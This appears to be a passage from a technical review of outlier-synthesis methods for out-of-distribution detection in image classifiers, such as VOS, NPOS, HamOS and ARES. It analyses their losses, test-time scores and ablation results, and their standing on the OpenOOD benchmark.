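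With the variance of 0.1 that Tao and colleagues use for training from scratch, noise in 512 coordinates has a length of about 7.2. Adding this noise turns a boundary embedding of length 10 by about 36 degrees and one of length 1 by about 82 degrees, which leaves little of the original direction. How well "spraying" points around the edge of the data describes NPOS therefore depends on the scale of the embedding.

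The shortcut does not obviously save draws either. With a 5% tail, the exact sampler would need an average of 20 candidates per outlier, while the shortcut draws 1,000 candidates around each boundary embedding. Even so, training on ImageNet-100 took only slightly longer with NPOS (30.8 minutes) than with VOS (30.0 minutes).

### Results with a pretrained network

In their main experiments, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a network that gives an image and its caption similar embeddings. They trained its last two blocks on ImageNet-100 for 20 epochs and added the outlier loss after ten. Their classification loss pulls the image embeddings of each class towards the text embedding of the class name, which makes the classes compact.

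VOS normally uses an ordinary classification loss, so the comparison also includes VOS+, which uses the compact-class loss and differs from NPOS only in its outliers. The table gives averages over four OOD test sets: plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and textures.

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 41.87 | 92.98 |
| Energy score | 19.27 | 94.99 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 17.91 | 95.16 |
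| VOS | 19.16 | 95.69 |
| VOS+ | 15.08 | 96.77 |
| NPOS with an ordinary classification loss | 17.94 | 95.75 |
| NPOS | 5.76 | 98.74 |

The comparison with VOS+ is the fairest test of the outliers, and NPOS has an FPR95 9.3 points lower. Without the compact-class loss, NPOS has an FPR95 of 17.94%, only 1.2 points below VOS and no better than the nearest-neighbour distance, which uses no outliers. This comparison with VOS is less clean because the two methods also use different scores at test time. The new outliers seem to help mainly when the classes are already compact.

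The compact-class loss is not enough by itself. In an ablation that varied the epoch at which the outlier loss starts, FPR95 was 32.68% when it started at epoch 20 of 20, which amounts to leaving it out. With the same classification loss, Gaussian outliers reduced FPR95 to 15.08% and NPOS outliers reduced it to 5.76%, so the simpler Gaussian outliers gave about two thirds of the total improvement.

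The headline figure is somewhat lucky. Over five training runs, NPOS averaged 7.43% with a standard deviation of 0.8, and VOS averaged 18.26% with a standard deviation of 1.1. The gap remains large, but 5.76% is about two standard deviations better than the average run. Tuning may have contributed, because the ablations report the same 5.76% for the chosen settings and so appear to use the same four test sets:

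| Setting | Values tested | Best value | FPR95 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per boundary embedding | 600 to 1,400 | 1,000 | 5.76–19.26 |
| Softmax temperature | 5 to 10 | 8 | 5.76–13.83 |
| Boundary embeddings per class | 100 to 400 | 300 | 6.12–10.63 |
| Queue size per class | 1,000 to 3,000 | 1,500 | 5.76–8.75 |
| Starting epoch, of 20 | 0 to 20 | 10 | 5.76–32.68 |

Tao and colleagues describe NPOS as insensitive to the number of boundary embeddings, although the range of 4.5 points is more than five times the standard deviation between runs. The effect of the number of candidates is harder to understand. FPR95 was 19.26% with 600 candidates, 5.76% with 1,000 and 10.59% with 1,400, but the most extreme of that many normal draws differs little in its average distance from the mean, at about 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 standard deviations respectively.

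Very large noise also made detection worse, which they attribute to outliers that overlap with ID data. In a high-dimensional embedding, these outliers seem more likely to land far from every class, since strong noise moves points in nearly random directions. Outliers that are too easy to separate from ID data would explain the drop at least as well.

The choice to treat classes separately matters less. When NPOS measured neighbour distances across all classes at once, FPR95 rose from 5.76% to 7.99%.

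### Larger datasets and training from scratch

On the full ImageNet-1k, with its 1,000 classes, the lead over VOS+ shrinks to 3.4 points of FPR95, and AUROC is practically equal at 91.22% and 91.19%. The average hides a split between kinds of images. A similar split appears on CIFAR-100, where Tao and colleagues trained a network from scratch and compared NPOS with ordinary VOS. The figures are FPR95 in per cent:

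| ID data | OOD test images | Gaussian outliers | NPOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k (VOS+) | iNaturalist | 28.99 | 16.58 |
| | Textures | 61.02 | 46.12 |
| | SUN | 36.88 | 43.77 |
| | Places | 38.39 | 45.27 |
| | Average | 41.32 | 37.93 |
| CIFAR-100 (VOS) | House numbers | 76.55 | 17.98 |
| | LSUN | 75.61 | 28.90 |
| | Textures | 76.94 | 33.07 |
| | iSUN | 83.64 | 43.50 |
| | Places365 | 29.95 | 80.41 |
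| | Average | 68.18 | 40.77 |

With ImageNet-1k as the ID data, NPOS does better than VOS on plants and textures but worse on both scene datasets. With CIFAR-100, it does much better on four test sets but much worse on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, where its AUROC is 73.74%, compared with 94.02% for VOS. CIFAR-100 has classes such as forest, mountain and sea, so the embeddings of scene photographs may be close to those of its images. Two other methods that rely on the geometry of the embeddings also did badly on Places365, with FPR95s of 79.17% and 84.70%, compared with 44.15% for the energy score.

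But the VOS result on Places365 may be unusual. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025) ran both methods with another network in *ARES*, and on this pair of datasets VOS had an FPR95 of 80.37% and NPOS had 69.07%. The size of the reversal, and perhaps its direction, depends on the setup.

NPOS also had a lower average FPR95 than VOS when networks were trained from scratch on other ID data. It scored 10.16% against 27.88% on CIFAR-10, and 31.13% against 56.99% on ImageNet-100. None of the experiments from scratch includes VOS+, so they do not separate the effect of the outliers from that of the compact-class loss. The NPOS networks also trained for 500 epochs, whereas the ordinary classifiers used for the energy and nearest-neighbour scores trained for 100.

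### Later ways to choose outliers

Later methods differ from NPOS in how they describe the data and how far from it they put the outliers. Several replace the class Gaussians of VOS with another simple model.

#### A single density for all classes

To avoid outliers that fit another class, Kumar and colleagues fit a single density to the embeddings of all classes. Their method, Flow Feature Synthesis, uses a normalizing flow, an invertible network f that turns embeddings into coordinates with a standard Gaussian distribution. The density of an embedding follows from the density of its coordinates:

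$$p(z) = \mathcal{N}(f(z))\,\left|\det J(z)\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the standard Gaussian density and J is the matrix of derivatives of f, whose determinant measures how much f stretches the space around z. Only the transformed coordinates have to be Gaussian, so the embeddings can have almost any distribution. To make outliers, the method samples coordinates from the Gaussian, runs the flow backwards to get embeddings, and keeps the least likely ones.

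If the flow were exact, this rule would preserve the ranking that the hard cut at β destroys. Let u be the share of the data that are less likely than z. When the method keeps the least likely of N draws,

$$\frac{p(z)}{q(z)} = \frac{1}{N(1-u)^{N-1}}$$

This ratio rises steadily with u. For N = 200 and equal weights, the ideal probability of being ID is 0.005 for the least likely point, 0.036 at u = 1%, 0.5 at u = 2.6% and 0.993 at u = 5%. The score can therefore rank points within the tail. The number of draws determines where the default boundary lies.

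Kumar and colleagues found that more draws improved detection up to a point and then made it worse. Keeping more than one outlier from 200 draws also hurt detection, which they attribute to some of the kept points lying well inside the data. They also tried a sampler that starts from generated embeddings and moves them step by step toward lower density until their average log-likelihood matches that of the least likely ID embedding. This sampler places outliers close to the edge of the data, but it did worse than keeping the least likely draw. They suggest that outliers at the edge alone do not represent the space beyond it.

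The flow and the detector are trained together, and the loss that separates data from outliers updates both. This loss can therefore fall because the flow produces outliers that are easier to detect, not only because the detector improves. The likelihood loss counteracts this by keeping the flow close to the data.

#### Walking between the classes

NPOS builds every outlier around an outlying training point. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that such outliers bunch together and show this in a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. Their method, HamOS, spreads outliers through the space between classes instead.

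HamOS works with embeddings of length one, which lie on a sphere. For a pair of neighbouring classes, it scores how OOD-like a point is by averaging the distances from that point to the k-th nearest member of each class. It starts at the midpoint between the class centres and takes a random walk that favours points with higher scores. The walk uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current point as a moving particle. Each round gives the particle a random push and follows its path over the sphere for several small steps, while the slope of the score bends the path towards higher scores. The end of the path becomes the next outlier unless an acceptance test rejects it. An extra rule rejects points where the estimated ID density is much higher than at the starting midpoint, since these probably lie inside a class.

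The starting point matters more than the distance measure. If two class centres are 90 degrees apart, their midpoint is 0.77 from each. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is about 1.41 from nearly everything, so the walk favours a random direction over the midpoint by a factor of less than two. But almost the whole sphere consists of such directions, and a long enough walk would spend most of its time among them. Li and Zhang do not run the walk to convergence because they want a range of outliers, from the ambiguous to the clearly unfamiliar, and a short walk from the midpoint provides one.

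#### Moving away from the data

Unlike NPOS, Jung and colleagues want outliers as far from the ID data as possible. Their method, ARES, first mixes every training image with images of fractals to move it away from the original data. It then averages pairs of the resulting embeddings with random weights, fits a Gaussian to these averages, and takes the least likely 128 of 10,000 as outliers. ARES therefore still makes a Gaussian assumption, but it uses one Gaussian for all classes instead of one per class.

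ARES also uses the fractal mixtures as its ID examples, so p is the density of altered images and the network never trains on the originals alone. Some of ARES's benefit may come from this augmentation. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and one scene dataset as OOD, removing the fractal step raised FPR95 from 6.00% to 11.25%, a larger change than from removing either of the other two sampling steps.

#### Directions in which the data hardly vary

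*VOS* outliers lie in random directions from the class mean. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* uses directions in which the class hardly varies. It applies principal component analysis to the embeddings of each class, discards the leading directions that account for 90% of the variance, and moves from the class mean along one of the remaining directions or their average. A binary search finds the distances at which the Mahalanobis score equals the 95th and 99th percentiles of the scores for held-out data from that class, and the method picks a random distance between them.

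The percentiles are meant to make outliers neither trivial nor indistinguishable from the data. They do this in terms of Mahalanobis distance, but the whole distance lies along one direction. The main experiments use 128-dimensional embeddings, and for a Gaussian class with that many dimensions, the two percentiles of the squared distance are about 155 and 168. An outlier would have to be 12.5 to 13 standard deviations from the mean in its chosen direction and exactly at the mean in all the others, unlike any ordinary member of the class. The absolute distance can still be short, because the class varies so little in that direction, and the energy may hardly change over it.

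#### A ring on the sphere

VMF-GOS, the method of Peng and colleagues, describes each class by a von Mises–Fisher distribution with central direction μ and concentration κ. Let t be the cosine of the angle between an embedding and μ. When κ is large, the quantity ξ = 2κ(1 − t) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom, where d is the number of dimensions. The method draws ξ from between two and three standard deviations above its mean, converts it back to an angle, and places the outlier at that angle from μ in a random direction:

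$$v = t\mu + \sqrt{1-t^2}\,w$$

where w is a random unit vector perpendicular to μ. With d = 128 and κ = 500, a typical member of the class lies about 29 degrees from the centre, and the outliers lie between about 33 and 34 degrees.

The approximation is accurate only when κ is well above d. With κ = 50 in 128 dimensions, it would put a typical class member more than 90 degrees from the centre, although the true angle is about 70 degrees. The model also assumes that a class spreads equally in all directions around its centre. This is more restrictive than the shared-covariance Gaussians of VOS, but it leaves few parameters to estimate. Peng and colleagues designed the method for data in which some classes have very few examples, and they generate as many outliers for rare classes as for common ones.

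### Which methods keep the logistic loss?

Half of these methods still train a two-class branch with the logistic loss, and none of them uses the branch's output to score inputs at test time:

| Method | Loss on the outliers | Score at test time |
|---|---|---|
| NPOS | Logistic, on the embedding | Largest softmax probability |
| Flow Feature Synthesis | Logistic, on the energy | Energy |
| VMF-GOS | Logistic, on the energy, plus a contrastive loss | Energy, after a small change to the input |
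| HamOS | Penalty on assigning outliers to classes | Nearest-neighbour distance |
| ARES | Divergence between two energy distributions | Energy |
| Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis | Hinge loss on differences in energy | Energy |

The logistic loss has a minor role in VMF-GOS. The method also uses a contrastive loss, which pulls embeddings towards their own class and pushes them away from the outliers. On the version of CIFAR-10 with rare classes, Peng and colleagues report that the contrastive loss alone raised AUROC from 82.35% to 88.37%. Adding the logistic loss to the rest of the system raised AUROC from 90.99% to 91.65%.

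The losses that replace the logistic one do not estimate p/q. HamOS computes the softmax probability of each outlier for every class and averages the logarithms. Li and Zhang want to make outliers unlikely under all classes, so they minimise this average. But the probabilities add up to one, and the average is lowest when one class gets nearly all the probability. With two classes, the average is −0.69 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and −2.31 for 0.99 and 0.01. The loss as printed is therefore lower when predictions on outliers are confident, whereas the outlier exposure loss is lowest when the probabilities are equal. The formula may have the wrong sign.

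ARES fits one Gaussian to the energies of the ID examples in a batch and another to those of the outliers. It then increases the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Jung and colleagues prefer this to the logistic loss because it needs no extra branch. The divergence is symmetric, so it would be just as large if the ID examples had the higher energy, and the classification loss has to make their energy the lower one.

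*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* compares ID points with outliers in pairs. The loss is zero if the outlier's energy exceeds the ID point's by a margin, and otherwise it grows with the shortfall. The margin is the gap between the median and the 95th percentile of the ID scores in the batch, so it adapts during training, unlike the fixed margins of Liu and colleagues. The paper omits the energy's minus sign from the printed score, which would reverse the intended order. The loss depends only on energy differences, so it sets no absolute boundary, and the user has to choose a threshold from ID data afterwards.

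Direct comparisons disagree about which loss works best. With outliers from the flow, Kumar and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 44.15% for the logistic loss, 51.32% for a hinge loss and 52.83% for a loss based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class probabilities and a uniform distribution. Jung and colleagues found their divergence slightly better than the logistic loss, at 6.12% against 6.72%. But their complete method scored between 4.80% and 6.12% on the same pair of datasets in different experiments, so a difference of 0.6 points means little. With low-variance outliers, replacing the logistic loss with the pairwise hinge raised average AUROC from 88.28% to 90.77% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 80.84% to 78.47% on CIFAR-100.

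## What do the scores mean, and does the region close around the data?

The output of the two-class branch is a true probability only for inputs drawn from the training mixture of data and artificial outliers. In practice it serves to rank inputs, and several methods discard it after training. The loss also does not guarantee that the accepted region closes around the data. If the outliers form a narrow shell, even a perfect classifier can accept everything beyond the shell.

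### A probability for an artificial mixture

Du and colleagues call the output of VOS a "probabilistic score", in contrast to the raw energy. With equal weights, the ideal output is P = p/(p + q), the probability that a point is data when half of all points are outliers. Suppose that a share π of the inputs in actual use are OOD, and that they have the same distribution as the artificial outliers. The probability that an input is ID is then

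$$\frac{(1-\pi)P}{(1-\pi)P+\pi(1-P)}$$

| Output P | 1% OOD | 10% OOD | 50% OOD | 90% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.961 | 0.692 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

An object with an output of 0.2 looks like a probable outlier, but if only 1% of objects are OOD, the probability that it is ID is 0.96. Adjusting for the share of OOD objects does not change how the inputs are ranked.

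The correction also requires real OOD inputs to resemble the artificial ones, which nobody can check in advance. In the earlier example, with standard normal data and uniform outliers between −5 and 5, the ideal output at x = 1.5 is 0.56. If half of the real inputs are OOD and cluster around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the true probability that an input at 1.5 is in-distribution is 0.21. The output cannot reflect this, because training did not use the real OOD distribution.

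Users therefore set the threshold by the share of ID data it accepts. Du and colleagues choose a threshold that accepts a high share, typically 95%. This requires only held-out ID data and fixes the false alarm rate at 5% whatever the OOD inputs look like, as long as the ID distribution stays the same.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common OOD objects are, as well as on the detector's error rates. With PASCAL VOC as the training data and COCO as the OOD test set, VOS had an FPR95 of 47.53%, meaning that it accepted 47.53% of OOD objects at the threshold that accepted 95% of ID objects. Among 10,000 objects of which 100 are OOD, this detector would reject 495 ID objects and about 52 OOD ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. If half of the objects were OOD, fewer than one in ten alarms would be false.

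Calibration tests compare stated probabilities with actual frequencies. Tao and colleagues report one for NPOS, using the expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. The figures are in per cent:

| ID data | Ordinary classification loss | NPOS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.19 | 4.02 |
| ImageNet-100, from scratch | 7.17 | 7.52 |
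| ImageNet-100, pretrained | 2.34 | 1.06 |
| ImageNet-1k, pretrained | 3.42 | 2.66 |

The effect is small, and its direction varies. These figures measure the calibration of the class probabilities, meaning whether the network's "car" predictions are correct as often as its confidence implies. Neither Tao and colleagues nor Du and colleagues test the two-class output in this way. Such a test would need new artificial outliers, and a good result would hold only for that mixture of data and outliers.

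### Why the scores saturate

When data and outliers are easy to separate, nearly all outputs are close to 0 or 1. In the earlier example with 1,024 dimensions, the data have a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate and the outliers 3, and the ideal score is

$$g^* = 1{,}125 - \tfrac{4}{9}r^2$$

where r is the distance from the centre. A typical data point, at r = 32, scores 670. A point at r = 40 scores 414, although it lies about 11 standard deviations outside the usual range of distances. In ordinary single-precision arithmetic, any score above about 17 gives a probability of exactly 1, so the two points tie. Ranking by g instead of the probability avoids the tie.

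A trained network would not reach such scores anyway. The slope of the logistic loss for an ID point is $-1/(1+e^{g})$, which is −0.5 at g = 0, −0.007 at g = 5 and −0.00005 at g = 10. Once the network separates the two sets well, the loss hardly changes it. The size of a score then depends on details such as the length of training and the penalty on large weights, and no longer measures log(p/q).

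Saturated scores can also give a false impression of success. The binary classifier that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and OpenImages accepted 0.04% of held-out OpenImages photographs but 77.5% of CIFAR-100 images.

### Energy, branch or softmax?

Applying a strictly increasing function to the energy changes the scale of the scores but not their ranking, so AUROC and FPR95 stay the same. This limits what the VOS branch can contribute at test time, because its only input is the energy.

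The two images from Liu and colleagues had energies of −11.19 for the CIFAR-10 photograph and −7.11 for the house number. A branch with φ(E) = E + 9 turns these into probabilities of 0.90 and 0.13. With φ(E) = 3(E + 9), they become 0.999 and 0.003. Both branches rank every set of inputs exactly as the energy does, even though the second gives probabilities much closer to 1 and 0.

Du and colleagues' nonlinear branch need not preserve the order. According to a May 2022 note in their code's instructions, copied on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, this branch replaced a logistic regression and was "slightly better". The change may explain why the paper has two figures for its headline improvement, 7.87 and 9.36 points. The 1.49-point difference between them is about half the standard deviation between runs, so the logistic regression, which preserves the order, seems to have provided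 most of the benefit.

The branch may not have been used in the CIFAR test. The GitHub command for evaluating the CIFAR networks sets the score to "energy". If the published results came from this command, the fall in FPR95 from 33.01% to 24.87% is due entirely to changes in the energies. The command for object detection also turns on an energy option, but it is unclear from the command whether the branch then transforms the energy.

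Tao and colleagues score inputs in NPOS with a softmax over their similarities to the class prototypes, because they expect an ID input to match one prototype closely. The softmax depends only on the differences between the similarities, so an input can score high without a close match. Suppose there are three classes with perpendicular prototypes and the temperature is 0.1, the value used for training from scratch. An embedding with cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 has a confidence of 0.995, and so does one with 0.6, 0 and 0, although the first is 26 degrees from its prototype and the second is 53 degrees away. A branch that received the embedding could give the two embeddings different scores.

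*Image based Outlier Synthesis* (Regmi, 2026) also separates the training loss from the test score. It computes the score after slightly changing the parts of the input with the largest gradients.

### Detector or regulariser?

If the branch plays no part at test time, the loss can help only as a regulariser, an extra training term that changes what the rest of the network learns. The NPOS experiments show that this effect can be large. In 20 epochs of fine-tuning on ImageNet-100, Tao and colleagues varied when the outlier loss started:

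| Epochs with the outlier loss | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32.68 |
| 5 | 16.21 |
| 10 | 5.76 |
| 15 | 5.79 |
| 20 | 9.36 |

Reducing the weight of the outlier loss to 0.01 brought the results closer to those of the classification loss alone. Tao and colleagues attribute the gain to "model regularization."

Bitterwolf and colleagues separated the two roles more cleanly. They trained a classifier and a two-class branch in one network, with real photographs as outliers, and then tested each output by itself. The figures are FPR95 in per cent, averaged over several OOD test sets:

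| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of an ordinary classifier | 53.01 | 67.57 |
| Confidence of a classifier trained with the branch | 29.34 | 67.23 |
| Branch trained in a separate network | 23.49 | 32.50 |
| Branch trained with the classifier | 19.56 | 31.86 |

On CIFAR-10, training with the branch nearly halved the FPR95 of the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100, the average barely changed, but the results on individual test sets changed a lot. FPR95 fell from 78.33% to 5.00% on photographs of classrooms and rose from 22.60% to 97.70% on uniform noise. The branch in the same network rejected all the noise. Discarding the branch can therefore lose most of what the network learned from the loss, and the regularising effect can make the classifier's confidence worse at detecting inputs far from the data.

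Virtual outliers may behave differently because they enter the network at the last layer and cannot directly train the earlier layers. The level-set theorem applies only to the branch, so good results with a softmax or energy score are not evidence that the method has found a level set.

### A shell of outliers can leave the outside open

Du and colleagues argue that virtual outliers help estimate a "compact decision boundary", and Tao and colleagues make a similar claim for NPOS. A one-dimensional example shows that outliers close to the data do not guarantee a compact boundary, even with unlimited training data.

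Let p be the standard normal density. Half of the outliers come from a normal distribution centred at 3 and half from one centred at −3, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. For positive x, leaving out the negligible contribution of the far cluster, the ideal score with equal weights is

$$g^*(x) = -\frac{x^2}{2} + 2(x-3)^2 = 1.5\,(x-2)(x-6)$$

The score is positive for |x| < 2, negative for 2 < |x| < 6, and positive again for |x| > 6, so the classifier accepts points near the centre of the data and everything beyond ±6. The score is about 17 at the centre, −6 at x = 4, and 48 at x = 10. Raising the threshold does not close the region around the data, because any threshold low enough to accept the centre also accepts everything beyond ±7.9.

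The classifier accepts the outer region because the outliers have thinner tails than the data. Both densities are tiny at 10, but the outlier density is far smaller. If the outlier clusters had a standard deviation of 1, the same as the data, the classifier would reject everything beyond about ±1.73.

The classifier with the open region is excellent by the usual measures, wrongly rejecting 4.6% of the data and wrongly accepting 2.3% of the outliers. Only about two data points in a billion fall beyond ±6, and outliers are just as rare there, so no realistic test set drawn from the two distributions would reveal the problem.

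For the same reason, a trained network would not learn the rise beyond 6. Its score there is an extrapolation, which may stay negative and so be safer than the ideal score, but the loss does not ensure this.

How much this problem affects a method depends on how the method samples its outliers. If the Gaussian model behind VOS were exact, its outliers would have tails at least as heavy as the data's. Keeping the least likely of 10,000 draws would make outliers up to 10,000 times as dense as data in the far tail, so the ideal score would stay negative there. VMF-GOS draws its outliers from a ring with a hard outer edge, about 34 degrees from the class centre in the earlier example. Beyond that edge q is zero, so if a branch received the whole embedding, its ideal score there would be infinite wherever there are any data.

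### Energy cannot enclose the data

A second argument applies to any detector that thresholds the energy, whatever its outliers. In most classifiers, each logit is a linear function of the embedding plus a constant. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials of such functions is convex, so the energy, which has a minus sign, is concave. For any two embeddings and any λ between 0 and 1,

$$E(\lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda) z_2) \ge \lambda E(z_1) + (1-\lambda) E(z_2)$$

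If two embeddings have energies above the threshold, so does every point on the line segment between them, so the rejected set is convex. If any point is accepted, a plane separates it from the rejected set, and everything on that point's side of the plane is also accepted, which makes the accepted set unbounded. The same holds for any increasing function of the energy, including a linear branch with the expected sign, and for the class weights in VOS, which only add constants to the logits.

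In the example with classes centred at −2 and +2 and logits of −2x and 2x, a threshold of −3 rejects the points between about −1.5 and 1.5, in the gap between the classes, and accepts all others, however far they are from the data. The accepted region therefore does not close around the data.

Something similar happens in higher dimensions if the class weight vectors average to zero, which ordinary training with weight decay encourages. Moving in any direction that changes the logits then raises at least one of them without limit, so the energy eventually falls below any threshold. The outlier loss can shift the average away from zero and keep the energy high in some directions, but it can't make the accepted set bounded.

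This argument does not apply to a nonlinear branch, which can also reject very low energies. In the example, accepting only energies between −6 and −3 gives two bounded regions, from 1.5 to 3 on either side. The loss may even favour such a branch. Under the Gaussian model, virtual outliers have the same average logits as the data but a slightly wider spread, which could make both very high and very low energies more common among outliers.

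This convexity holds in embedding space. Du and colleagues plot their toy problem in the input plane, where the confident region closes around the three clusters. This is possible because the hidden layers between input and embedding can bend the boundary.

#### Directions that the energy ignores

Even a nonlinear branch cannot close the region when the embedding has more dimensions than there are classes. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2025), in *FEVER-OOD*, point out that the last layer then has a null space, a set of directions in which an embedding can move without changing any logit. However far the embedding moves in these directions, the energy and every function of it stay the same. With 128 dimensions and the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the null space has at least 118 dimensions. In the object detector of Du and colleagues, the null space has more than 1,000 of the embedding's 1,024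 dimensions.

To shrink the null space, Isaac-Medina and colleagues add a linear layer that compresses the embedding before the class outputs. The first version of their paper, *FEVER-OOD* (2024), reports the effect for VOS and Flow Feature Synthesis, with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The last two columns are FPR95 in per cent:

| Dimensions after compression | Smallest possible null space | VOS | Flow Feature Synthesis |
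|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (no extra layer) | 118 | 33.30 | 33.96 |
| 96 | 86 | 29.89 | 27.96 |
| 64 | 54 | 31.20 | 33.92 |
| 32 | 22 | 35.65 | 30.77 |
| 10 | 0 | 37.18 | 38.48 |

The last row has the worst results, but it should have the best if the null space were the main weakness of these methods. VOS may have done worse partly because its classification accuracy fell from 94.85% to 89.64%, but Flow Feature Synthesis kept its accuracy and still did worse. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so the smaller differences mean little.

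Compression is also an incomplete remedy, because it removes the null space only from the smaller space where the method now generates its outliers. The extra layer is linear, so the logits are still a linear function of the original 128 coordinates, and at least 118 directions in the original embedding still don't affect them.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues also address directions in which the logits change only slightly. A movement of length d outside the null space changes the logits by at least dσ, where σ is the smallest singular value of the last layer's weight matrix. To increase this minimum change, they add a penalty proportional to 1/σ to the loss. In *FEVER-OOD*, this penalty lowered the FPR95 of VOS from 33.30% to 29.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.44% to 67.71% on CIFAR-100, using the best of several penalty weights. But with ImageNet-100 as ID data and outliers from an image generator,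 it raised FPR95 from 39.98% to 65.90%.

### What limits the harm

An unbounded accepted region matters only if real inputs reach its outer parts. Pixel values have limits, and a continuous network maps a bounded set of images to a bounded set of embeddings. Embeddings from a ReLU layer are also never negative, which rules out most directions. If Pearce and colleagues are right that the embeddings of unfamiliar inputs are mostly close to those of familiar ones, overlap near the data causes more errors than the unbounded part of the region far away.

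Normalising the embedding removes the problem of length. NPOS scores inputs by cosine similarity, so multiplying an embedding by 100 leaves its score unchanged. A random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to every prototype. With ten perpendicular prototypes in 512 dimensions and a temperature of 0.1, the largest softmax probability for a random direction would be about 0.18. An embedding with a similarity of 0.9 to one prototype and 0 to the others would have a largest probability of 0.999. The accepted region is then a set of cones around the prototypes, although the cones can be wide. An embedding 63 degrees from one prototype, a similarity of 0.45, and perpendicular to the others would still have a largest probability of 0.91.

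Broader outliers, which Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend, deal with the problem more directly. In the shell example, suppose 10% of the outliers come from a uniform distribution between −20 and 20 instead. The inner boundary hardly moves, and the classifier now rejects everything from about 2.01 to 20, which closes the outer region as far as the outliers reach.

Uniform outliers cannot fill a high-dimensional space, but methods such as ARES, by Jung and colleagues, at least place outliers farther from the data.

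Training with real outliers gives encouraging results in tests far from the data. The branch that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained with a classifier, using OpenImages photographs as outliers, had an FPR95 of 0.00% on uniform and smoothed noise for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 17.51% of the uniform noise and 65.81% of the smoothed noise. VOS and NPOS train with virtual outliers, but their main tests use photographs and textures, so those tests provide no comparable evidence.

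### Joint training moves the densities

VOS and NPOS keep changing the embedding while the branch learns, which also changes p and q, so the level-set theorem applies only to p and q at a given moment. The outliers also lag behind the embedding, because the Gaussians partly describe embeddings that the network no longer produces. By default, pytorch-ood keeps a queue of 1,000 embeddings per class, or 10,000 for CIFAR-10, which takes about 78 steps to replace with batches of 128.

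More important is what joint training rewards. If the branch is ideal for the current embedding and the two averages in the loss have equal weight, their sum is

$$2\log 2 - 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p,q)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The sum is 1.386 when data and outliers have the same distribution and 0 when they do not overlap. Any further reduction has to come from the embedding, by making p and q more different. Joint training therefore tends towards the saturated case, in which the scores say least about the densities.

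VOS samples its outliers from Gaussians with the same class means and covariance as the data, so the outlier loss can fall when the embeddings become less Gaussian in a way that affects the energy. Training on this loss can therefore weaken the Gaussian assumption used to sample the outliers, although the loss's low weight of 0.1 and the classification loss limit the effect.

Freezing the network and training a new branch on the final embeddings would restore the theorem's main condition. This would not reproduce NPOS's gains, which come from moving the embeddings, but the new branch could provide a second score alongside the softmax.

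## Do the gains hold up in later comparisons?

The gains reported for VOS and NPOS hold up only partly. On the main shared benchmark, VOS performs almost the same as the energy score of an ordinary classifier. NPOS is good at detecting images very unlike the training data but often does worse than softmax confidence on images that resemble it. Energy fine-tuning with real outliers appears in fewer later tests, but it did well in one test on plant diseases.

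### The OpenOOD benchmark

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*, using shared code and datasets. The project also maintains public leaderboards, listed in OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

The benchmark divides OOD images into two groups. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the near-OOD images are photographs of other objects, from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet-200, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, the grouping depends on how hard detectors found each test set. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over three training runs of a ResNet-18 network:

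| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 | 83.34 | 90.13 |
| Energy score | 87.58 | 91.21 | 80.91 | 79.77 | 82.50 | 90.86 |
| VOS | 87.70 | 90.83 | 80.93 | 81.32 | 82.51 | 91.00 |
| Outlier exposure, real images | 94.82 | 96.00 | 88.30 | 81.41 | 84.84 | 89.02 |

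VOS and the energy score differ by less than 0.4 points in five of the six columns. In the sixth, far-OOD detection with CIFAR-100, VOS leads by 1.55 points, about 2.5 times the energy score's standard deviation, but the nearest-neighbour distance reached 82.40% without any retraining. In the original CIFAR-10 experiments, VOS had led the energy score by 2.2 points on one network and 0.8 on the other.

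VOS is almost as accurate as the ordinary classifier. Its accuracy was 0.75 points lower on CIFAR-10, roughly the variation between runs, and less than 0.2 points lower on the other two datasets.

Du and Li, who developed VOS and NPOS, also co-wrote the benchmark, so hostility to these methods can't explain the weak results. Tuning might explain some of them. Zhang and colleagues searched for the best settings for scores that need no retraining, but used the official settings where possible for methods that require training. VOS is sensitive to its settings, and the best ones for a ResNet-18 may differ from those published for other networks.

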